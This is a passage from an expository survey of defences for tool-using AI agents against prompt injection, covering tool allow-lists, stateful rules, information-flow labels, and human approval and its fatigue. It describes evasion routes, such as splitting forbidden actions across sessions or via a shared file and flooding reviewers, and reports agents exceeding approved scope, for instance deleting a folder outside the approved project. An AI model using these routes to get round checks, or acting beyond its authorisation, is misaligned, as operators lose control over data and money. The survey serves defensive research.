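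Shavit tested different combinations of the checks on 76 tasks. Each row of the table shows the trade-off between attack success and interrupted legitimate tasks for one combination. The checks block calls that use an unplanned tool or come out of order, and flag calls with unexpected arguments for review. The attack figures assume that flagged calls don't run.

| Checks in use | Attack success | Legitimate tasks blocked | Blocked or flagged |
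|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools, lookups exempt | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Tools and order | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Tools and arguments, lookups exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |
| Full audit | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Full audit, lookups exempt | 2.0% | 23.2% | 31.6% |

Attack success here counts attacks that get past the check at the first harmful step, such as sending data or money. Exempting lookups of the user's own data doesn't raise it, because an injected lookup does no damage until the agent acts on the result. The exemption doesn't extend to fetching web pages, since an agent can leak data in the address it requests. When Shavit exempted those as well, attack success under the full audit rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. An operator who exempts lookups also loses the plan's limit on what the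 agent reads, and has to rely on search permissions and record filters instead.

The full audit without the exemption is a poor choice because it blocks more legitimate tasks than the version with the exemption and stops no more attacks at the harmful step. The choice among the exempt versions depends on how disruptive an interruption is. In the earlier invented workload of 10,000 tasks, 100 of which involve an attempted attack, adding the order check to the version that checks tools and arguments would prevent two or three more attacks. It would also block about 1,430 more legitimate tasks outright, some of which the looser version would have flagged for review. If each blocked task takes ten minutes of staff time, that is roughly 100 hours for each additional attack prevented.

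The looser version is more disruptive than its 8.8% suggests. It interrupts a quarter of legitimate tasks if flagged calls have to wait, and its attack success is higher than 4.3% if they don't. Shavit therefore gave the flagged calls to a second model, which saw the request, the plan and the earlier calls but no tool results. In one set of runs, this model cleared a quarter of the wrongly flagged calls and none of the 226 harmful ones, which reduced the share of legitimate tasks interrupted from 27.6% to 21.1%.

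All of these figures come from replaying old logs of GPT-4o. A replay cannot show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to finish the task or carry out the attack. When Shavit ran a live pilot with GPT-5.2, the fixed attack failed in all 20 runs without a defence, so the audit could not reduce its success rate any further.

A simpler defence did nearly as well in the published live runs on the same tasks. A model picked the tools the request seemed to need and removed the rest before the agent started. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. An agent that never sees a tool can plan without it, which may be why the defence didn't reduce task completion. On AgentDyn, however, Li and colleagues found that the same defence reduced GPT-4o's completed tasks from 53.3% to 8.3%, because it had removed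 tools that became necessary only later.

### Attacks that use a tool the task needs

A list of allowed tools works best when the attacker needs a tool that the task doesn't. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs to list transactions and send money, so a generated list would allow both, and an attacker could use the same tools to steal money. Rules that restrict the tools' arguments don't help much if a model writes them from the request alone, because the request contains neither the recipient's name nor the amount.

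*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that refer to results the agent hasn't obtained yet. For this request, the rule would let the agent list transactions, then send money only to a sender listed in last week's transactions, and only in an amount listed there. The model writes the rule before the agent reads anything, and ordinary code fills in the names and amounts later. Such rules are stateful, meaning that what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and found. The shop's engineers did something similar by hand when they tied each refund to the card on the order.

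For a to-do list, Sapien leaves some of the rules to be written later. The first rules let the agent fetch the list the user named, and a model then writes the rest from the list's contents. In Progent's example, that model would never receive the recent emails, so the line about forwarding the inbox couldn't influence it. Nobody would have to approve an expansion of the rules either, because the user had delegated the choice of tasks to the list. But an attacker who can edit the list can decide what the rules allow. Progent with manual approval would at least give a person the chance to object.

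Tiffany and colleagues tested the rules by assuming that the attacker fully controlled the agent, then checking whether the rules allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Their results are therefore not comparable with the attack success rates for Progent, where many injections never fool the agent. As a baseline, they had models generate a simple list of allowed tools for each task.

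| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by tool lists | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon has 108 long tasks that together involve more than 600 tools. It contains no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212. Most of these misuse the tools and data that each task requires, which is why tool lists score low. On AgentDojo, by contrast, an attacker often needs a tool that the user's task doesn't.

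Stateful rules help when the attack differs from the task in a recipient, an amount or a file name, but often it doesn't. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a summary file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The task and the attack use the same tool and file and differ only in the meaning of the text. Such attacks made up 84% of those that Sapien failed to block on Toolathlon. In most of the others, the rules were looser than necessary, for example fixing the folder for a new file but not its name.

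Sapien can ask a model a narrow question about such text, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The test assumed that the attacker would always fool that model, so Sapien may do better in practice. On AgentDojo, more than a third of the unblocked attacks were only meant to make the agent write a certain sentence in its answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

Agents completed only slightly fewer tasks under the tighter rules. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no rules. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien, compared with 45 without rules. Coarse lists can block more legitimate work than detailed rules do. In a task involving an emailed to-do list, one generated coarse list prohibited all email because the user hadn't asked to send any, and the task failed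 because the to-do list required a reply. Sapien waited for the to-do list and then allowed a reply only to its sender.

Some of Sapien's false denials came from small mismatches. One rule required "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database had "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, 11 of the 20 tasks in which Sapien denied a call ended in failure. The denied call was usually the payment or message the user wanted, and the agent had no other way to send it.

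The larger drawback is the delay. Writing the rules took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, often longer than the agent needed for the task itself. Toolathlon tasks took 679 seconds on average with Sapien and 548 without it. A clerk who wants one $64 refund would notice a delay of a minute or more, so a shop might keep its handwritten rules for routine refunds and generate new ones only for longer or unusual requests.

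## Limiting actions according to what the agent has read

Suppose a customer, Dana, opens a ticket about a cracked kettle in order 5512. She also asks the shop to confirm the delivery address for order 5513, which she says is hers but belongs to another customer, Ravi. The shop's rules allow its refund agent to look up any order and reply to whoever opened a ticket. If the agent looks up order 5513 and includes the address in its reply, Dana learns where Ravi lives, even though both calls follow the rules.

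A gate that judges each call separately can't stop this leak without also stopping ordinary replies. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a rule should therefore depend on everything the agent has done so far, and sometimes on what other agents have done. In one example, a bank's advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal and then gives a task to an agent on the trading side. Neither agent breaks a rule of its own, but together they may carry information across a barrier that the bank has to maintain. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

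Sapien's generated rules depend on earlier results, but a model has to write them for each task. An operator can also write standing rules about what an agent may do after it reads certain kinds of data.

### The Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows them can send the attacker the private data.

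Meta has a design rule based on a similar combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new messages from any sender, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Under the rule, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
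- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two* notes that Willison's version covered only data theft. Adding changes of state extends the rule to unwanted purchases and altered files. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

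A designer can apply the rule before writing any code. For example, Email-Bot could draft replies without sending them, or read messages only from known colleagues. But the refund agent reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders and pays out money, so it needs all three properties for nearly every ticket. The rule requires the shop to supervise the agent but gives no way to distinguish safe replies from dangerous ones.

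An agent with only two of the properties can also cause some harm. One that reads public reviews and posts on the shop's website could publish an attacker's text even if it can't access anything private. Meta's rule is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

### Forbidden combinations of actions

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual actions. The gate sorts each call into a type, such as reading, writing or sending externally, and records which types the agent has used in the session. If the policy forbids reading and sending externally in the same session, an agent that has read a document can no longer send an external email.

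Muruaga proves that this prevents every harmful outcome that requires a pair of actions the policy forbids. The guarantee therefore depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the gate blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts got through. The test supplied the attacker's call directly, so these figures don't depend on whether the injection would have led a model to make that call.

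An attacker can avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step. The agent might read a document, copy it into a shared file and then send it to a colleague's account, without sending anything outside the company. Muruaga's gate can also forbid an ordered series of three or more types, which stops this route. But it can't stop an attack that spreads its steps over two sessions, because each session starts with an empty history. Rules about combinations also do little against attacks that need only one action. In 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 cases of direct harm, the attacker's call got through.

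Legitimate tasks use the same combinations of actions. Muruaga allows a pair when the declared task requires both actions, but the refund agent has to read an order and write to a customer for every ticket. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed under attack fell by 13.9 percentage points with the full system, which includes several other checks, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving held calls. To stop Ravi's address from reaching Dana while letting her own details through, the gate has to check whose data the reply contains.

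### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control provides this by attaching labels to data and passing them on to whatever is made from the data. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt it to agents at Microsoft. In their system, a secrecy label lists who may read a piece of data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have tampered with it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result inherits the stricter label of each kind:

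readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)  
result is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

Software outside the model can't reliably determine which passages in the context influenced a sentence the model writes, so it gives all of the model's output the combined label of the whole context.

The gate can then make two checks. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is among its permitted readers. For Dana's ticket, the labels change as follows:

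| Step | Who may read the context | Trust label |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk asks the agent to answer the ticket | Anyone | Trusted |
| The agent reads Dana's ticket | Dana and support staff | Untrusted |
| The agent reads order 5512 | Dana and support staff | Untrusted |
| The agent reads order 5513 | Support staff only | Untrusted |

The agent's reply inherits the label in the last row. Dana isn't a permitted reader, so the gate blocks the message however the agent words it. The same check would stop the assistant from leaking Project X's revenue to Bob as a meeting date, because Bob isn't permitted to read the revenue report.

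Labels can also block harmless actions. After reading order 5513, the agent can't even send Dana an apology, because the software treats the apology as if it might contain Ravi's address. The trust check blocks actions even earlier, because reading any ticket makes the context untrusted. The gate would then block refunds for honest customers as well as dishonest ones.

Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data don't flow directly into a forbidden place. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices. As with search permissions, the system enforces the labels even when they are wrong.

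### Clearance levels and mixed flows

A simpler policy sorts data into a few levels instead of listing its readers. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares two such policies in a monitor called FORGE. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it.

The first policy gives agents, files and email recipients clearance levels. An agent can't read a file above its own level or send email to anyone below it. The second lets the agent read every file but blocks an email when three conditions hold:

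block if the recipient is external AND the email depends on untrusted input AND the email depends on sensitive data

In the test, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contained an instruction, presented as part of a compulsory audit, to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. It never sent them under either policy. An agent with "secret" clearance couldn't open the plans, while one with "top secret" clearance could open them but not send them out. The mixed-flow policy blocked the email because it depended on both the vendor's document and the plans.

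The agent also completed a harmless version of the task in all five trials under each policy. One attack and one harmless task can't show which policy would interfere less with ordinary work, but the rules suggest some differences. The clearance policy compares the recipient with the agent instead of with the data, so a top-secret agent couldn't email a public price list to a customer. The mixed-flow policy would allow that, but it would also let the agent email the merger plans to an outsider by mistake, as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted. To guard against the agent's own errors as well as attacks, an operator would need something closer to clearance levels.

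Neither policy suits the refund agent. Every ticket is untrusted and every order is sensitive, so the mixed-flow policy would block all replies to customers once the agent had read a ticket and an order. Clearance levels would also block them unless the shop gave customers the same clearance as the agent. Dana could then receive Ravi's address. A list of readers for each order takes more work to maintain, but it lets the agent discuss Dana's order with her.

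### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that can handle untrusted text without making its whole context untrusted. When a tool returns such text, the software stores it in a variable and shows only the variable's name to the planner, the model that chooses the next step. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents.

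If a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, the planner fetches the emails and receives a variable that refers to them. It passes the variable to a second, quarantined model, which can read the emails but can't call tools. That model's summary is returned as another variable, and the planner calls the Slack tool to send it to the colleague the user named. An injection in an email might corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient.

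For some tasks, the planner needs information about the text before it can continue. It might query the quarantined model on whether an email requests a meeting and accept only "yes" or "no". A policy can allow this answer to influence later actions because a single yes or no can't carry new instructions. The answer may still be wrong. If the refund agent checks whether a ticket reports damage, the answer will be "yes" even if the customer is lying about the kettle.

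The planner can also read a variable's full contents. The context then becomes untrusted, which restricts what the agent can do next.

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed without an attack. The ordinary agent reads everything directly.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
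| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovered some of the utility lost to the checks, except in Travel, where GPT-4o often had trouble using the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the Travel tasks.

After excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent without label checks and 21 on FIDES without them. The 21 succeeded because the FIDES planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions in it. With label checks, no attack succeeded against either agent. But they had marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A shop would have to work out which fields an outsider can write to.

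CaMeL (Debenedetti and others, 2025) is stricter about planning. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any other data. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. Text from an email or a web page can change the value of a variable, but it can't add a step to the program.

An attacker who can supply one of the values in a fixed program can still cause harm. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, "read the bill, then pay the account on it" is the right plan, but it sends the money to a fraudster if the fraudster wrote the account number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy for each tool checks these records before the tool runs. A policy for payments could reject any account number that came from outside the user's request.

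*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences like FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks because it can't replan. FIDES can open a variable and choose its next step based on the contents, but the checks may then block that step.

Fixed programs also become unwieldy when the agent can't predict what it will find. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for operating a computer averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that each tool needs a description of its output format because the program has to process results the planner hasn't seen. Record filters require the same descriptions.

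Some later systems keep the labels but drop the separation between planning and execution. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a single agent that plans as it goes and reports utility in a similar range to CaMeL's. In the only attack counted as successful, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a model that has read untrusted text can still call tools within the limits that the labels set.

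Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual comparison with an undefended agent, because many real assistants ask for approval before every consequential action. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents running o3-mini could finish without asking anyone. An agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, the same agent with label checks 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Its planner knows the policies and the current labels, so it can avoid opening variables that would block a later step. Label checks therefore reduce the need for approvals, but an operator whose agent already acts without any would still see it finish fewer tasks on its own.

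### The cost of strict checks

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) measured the drawbacks of label checks separately from those of planning in advance. Like CaMeL, SPA writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It then follows the labels through every step and branch and rejects the whole plan if any step would break a rule. The planner gets no second attempt because an attacker might exploit repeated revisions.

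With GPT-5.4-nano as the planner, turning on the checks reduced utility on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. Attack success fell from 0.4% to 0.0% across 949 runs. The checks stopped about 53% of all runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted input.

If each of the 97 user tasks counts equally, the agent completed about 51 without the checks and 27 with them. The checks prevented four successful attacks, all on the same banking task. That is a poor tradeoff on these figures, but the checks had little to prevent, because the benchmark's fixed attack is mostly designed to redirect the planner, and SPA's planner never reads the injected text. The checks matter more when an attacker replaces a value that the plan will use, such as an account number on an invoice, which these runs hardly tested.

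SPA also stores labels with the results it keeps for later. Suppose a user asks on Monday for the details of an invoice and on Tuesday tells the agent to pay it. The account number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday, so an attacker can't remove the restriction by waiting for a new session, which is possible with Muruaga's gate. On a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests, the checks reduced utility from 62.5% to 35.3%, although attack success was already 0.3% without them.

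### Why legitimate work needs untrusted values

People often give an agent a task because the details it needs are in someone else's document, as with the bill and the shared article that the NOMOS gate blocked. Costa and colleagues found that many banking tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A rule against acting on untrusted data forbids these tasks even if the model makes no mistakes.

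A more selective rule can depend on where each argument came from and whether the user requested the action. Palumbo and colleagues wrote such a rule and compared it with the FIDES policy using AgentDojo's built-in GPT-4o agent. All three set-ups in the table repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Utility without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 83.7% | 14.1% |
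| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rule on requests and arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The selective rule nearly doubled utility compared with the FIDES policy while allowing only slightly more attacks, so it is the better choice for an ordinary office assistant. It still lowered utility by about 21 percentage points. An operator also has to decide for each tool which arguments may come from outside, and a wrong decision can let an attacker choose the recipient of a payment.

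Splitting work among several agents can limit how far restrictive labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Each task had 20 tool calls divided among five agents. When four of the calls returned sensitive data, the share of calls affected by sensitive labels was about 5 percentage points higher if all messages went through a central agent than if agents were linked directly. Adding agents reduced the spread, but in a fully connected system the number of links to monitor grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, because a task that combines sensitive data with other data has to bring them together somewhere.

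The shop could at least start a fresh context for each ticket. The agent could then look up order 5513 for Ravi's own ticket without blocking its reply to Dana.

### Relaxing a label

When a task requires restricted data, someone can relax the data's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, while declassification permits a specified release of sensitive data.

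Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with ten tasks on a to-do list. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, a person has to approve each of the ten actions. If the person endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again. But if an attacker had added a task to the list, the agent would trust that task too, and the person would get no second chance to notice it before the agent acted.

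Prudentia offers endorsement but not declassification. Kolluri and colleagues argue that a person should approve the particular message instead of lifting the restriction on the data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. For example, Ravi's address can go to the courier but not to Dana.

An agent that has read an injection might also try to endorse the attacker's data itself. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such systems, a value stays untrusted if untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse it. Endorsement also leaves secrecy labels unchanged, so endorsing a secret document doesn't make it public.

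*GIF* (2026) tries to avoid unnecessary restrictions by estimating how strongly each piece of the context influenced the model's output. The agent could then send Dana an apology that Ravi's order did not influence. In one version, a second language model uses the estimate to allow or deny the action. This can allow some work that would otherwise be blocked, but a bad estimate or a mistake by the second model may leak a secret.

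Ordinary software can sometimes endorse untrusted data after a narrow check. The refund agent takes the order number from Dana's ticket, which is untrusted. If the shop's records show that she placed that order, the software can endorse the number for a refund to the card used to pay. It can't endorse her claim that the kettle arrived cracked, because nothing in the records confirms it. If the shop pays without proof of damage, a false claim can cost it $64, but the money can't go to another account.

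## Asking a person, and reusing earlier approvals

If last week's store credit counts as a refund, paying Dana $64 for her kettle takes order 5512 over the shop's $200 limit. A rule allowing such payments would defeat the limit, but a rule denying them would leave Dana with a broken kettle and no refund. The gate therefore holds the call for a manager, who can ask Dana for a photo or use other information that no rule covers.

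### What a sound approval requires

If the agent writes the call again after the manager approves the refund, the new call could contain a different amount or order number, because the agent may have read another ticket in the meantime. To prevent this, the software has to store the call the manager saw and run that one. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the tool name, the arguments and a risk assessment, and sends the request to the approvers designated for that tool. The agent can do other work while it waits. If the request is approved, the software runs the stored call. If it is refused, the software gives the agent the approver's reason.

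An approval should also work only once. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, treats each approval as a permit for one operation with particular arguments. Sending the call uses up the permit, even if the tool then fails. If the payment system pays Dana but its confirmation gets lost, an agent with a reusable approval could try again and pay her twice. But with single-use approvals, the manager has to approve a second attempt even when the first one really did fail.

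An approval can also become outdated before the call runs. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves marking invoice 4711 as paid and then blocks the supplier. The paper's system, EffectMatch, rejects the old approval because the facts behind it have changed, although the call is the same. It also checks what the call does. If updating the invoice causes the database to add a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch reverses both changes before they become permanent. In one test, it rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault. However, it can't reverse a payment already sent to an outside system, and can only stop the steps that depend on it.

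The approver needs the authority and knowledge to decide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that approvers shouldn't benefit from the output they approve, which would rule out a manager approving a friend's refund.

If nobody answers, the call must not run. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, keeps a request as a draft unless a valid, time-limited permission covers it. The software in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) also waits for explicit approval, but operators can configure it to approve automatically. An operator who used that setting to clear a backlog would leave nobody reviewing the requests. If silence counts as denial, Dana may wait all weekend for $64, so the shop needs a deputy for the manager.

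Even an authorised approver can't judge a request that leaves out important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the action itself may not contain the information the approver needs. A request to refund $64 on order 5512 doesn't show the $150 credit, so the software has to add that information to the request.

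### Approval by habit

Progent's 0% attack success rate with manual approval assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Data from deployed agents suggest that few reviewers stay that alert. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to request approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

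Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This suggests that they examine plans more closely than commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. In the formula for remaining harm, an approver who refuses 13.6% of dangerous calls leaves 86.4% of the harm in place if all dangerous calls are equally damaging.

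A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Adding the testers' decisions would have blocked only 6 more. Anthropic developed the classifier and used these results to justify making it the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people may be more careful with their own files. But low stakes don't explain why the testers became less careful during a session, because the stakes didn't change.

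In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

Programmers' own accounts also suggest that some approve requests out of habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these practitioners, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The true share of careful readers is probably lower, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

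Asking more often can therefore reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A person who gets five requests can read each one, but may approve a malicious action hidden among 300 routine ones. The results come from a model of fatigue, not from human subjects, but they fit the decline among Anthropic's testers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out.

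Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that some experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This can work for a long programming task, where a person can stop the agent and undo its edits. It works badly for refunds, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

### Standing approvals

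An "always allow" button reduces the number of requests by turning one decision into a rule. The software then applies that prior example to every later call the rule covers. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A standing approval is often much broader than the decision behind it. Suppose a user lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and clicks "always allow". If the permission covers the whole search tool, the agent can later search the user's entire home directory. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that limits each standing approval. ConLeash describes each tool call by what the call reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and whether the call reads, changes or deletes anything. The user chooses how far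 the approval extends, for instance to one file or one folder, and only calls outside that boundary need a new request.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 sessions recorded by six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the user had approved earlier. An "always allow" rule flagged none of these 291 calls, Claude Code's classifier flagged 6, and ConLeash flagged 278. In one session, the user had approved work in one project, but the agent later deleted a folder in another.

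The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to decide what counted as a crossing. The classifier looks for dangerous commands, and many crossings may have been harmless. ConLeash relies on a language model to describe each call, so a wrong description can let a crossing through. Still, the zero for "always allow" doesn't depend on the quality of any model, because a rule that checks only the tool's name can't detect a new folder or recipient.

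Users can also write standing rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

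| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time per person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| A model, with doubtful cases sent to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| The person's standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

The standing rules did worst, mostly because participants approved unrequested actions when asked, rather than because the rules were too permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133 at the time. The rules also didn't reliably save time, because people had to set them up first.

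People asked to approve every action still let through about 40% of the unrequested ones, although 18 requests are too few to cause much fatigue. Nearly all of them agreed to let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may have been sensible changes of mind rather than errors, but they show that asking a person is a weak way to hold an agent to the original request when the extra action sounds helpful.

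Users also need a way to end standing approvals. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the desktop agent Claude Cowork had no in-app way for users to withdraw a session's access to a folder. Of the 21 research designs they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

### Predicting the user's answer

A standing rule covers only the kinds of call its author had in mind, but a model trained on earlier decisions can guess the answer to a new kind of request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an imagined assistant could share certain data with certain tools. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no that applied only once. A language model predicted each person's answers from their earlier answers, age, education and attitudes to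 privacy, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly.

| Earlier queries available from the user | Accuracy | Share of refusals wrongly predicted as permissions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A few examples raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, but from a low starting point. The test used only the 7,563 answers of "always" or "never", and 69.3% of those were "always", so a program that permitted everything would have been more accurate than the model without a history. That program would also have overridden every refusal, while the model overrode fewer than a third. Leaving out the one-time answers probably made the task easier, because people gave those when they weren't ready to commit.

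Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only if it was highly confident. At that rate, 1,000 automatic decisions would contain about 56 errors. The model was that confident on only 25.9% of requests, so 1,000 automatic decisions would require about 3,860 requests, and the user would have to decide the other 2,860.

At the same 94.4% accuracy, the harm depends on how many of the 56 errors are wrong refusals and how many are wrong permissions. The user can usually correct a wrong refusal and let the agent continue, but a wrong permission may give a stranger the user's passport number. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong refusal takes a minute to correct and a wrong permission causes $200 of damage. With 50 wrong refusals and 6 wrong permissions, the user loses 50 minutes and the damage is $1,200. If the numbers are reversed, the user loses six minutes and the damage is $10,000.

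When the model answered every request, its error rates implied roughly 47 wrong permissions and just over 100 wrong refusals per 1,000 decisions. It was especially cautious about payment details, refusing 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed, which is safe but would make a shopping agent nearly useless.

Wu and colleagues measured how often predictions matched what people chose, so a correct prediction can still be a bad decision. When participants mistakenly believed that a tool needed certain data, they shared the data about 78% of the time, and a perfect predictor would repeat that mistake. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared models' decisions with 14,682 decisions by smartphone users, and found that following each user's preferences improved agreement but could make the outcomes less safe.

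For payments, a standing approval with a narrow boundary is better than a predictor, because the user can read it and know which calls it covers. A predictor is more useful for frequent requests where a wrong prediction does little damage, such as sharing a film preference. It could allow those requests when its confidence is high and send everything else to the user.

### When an earlier approval stops being evidence

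The manager's approval of Dana's $64 refund is some evidence that she would approve similar refunds, but each difference between the requests weakens that evidence. If the next request names a new bank account, the earlier approval isn't evidence for it, because the manager never considered who owns that account. If the amount rises to $640, she might want proof that she didn't need for $64. A standing approval for refunds up to $64 would also need a limit on the total, like the shop's $200 rule.

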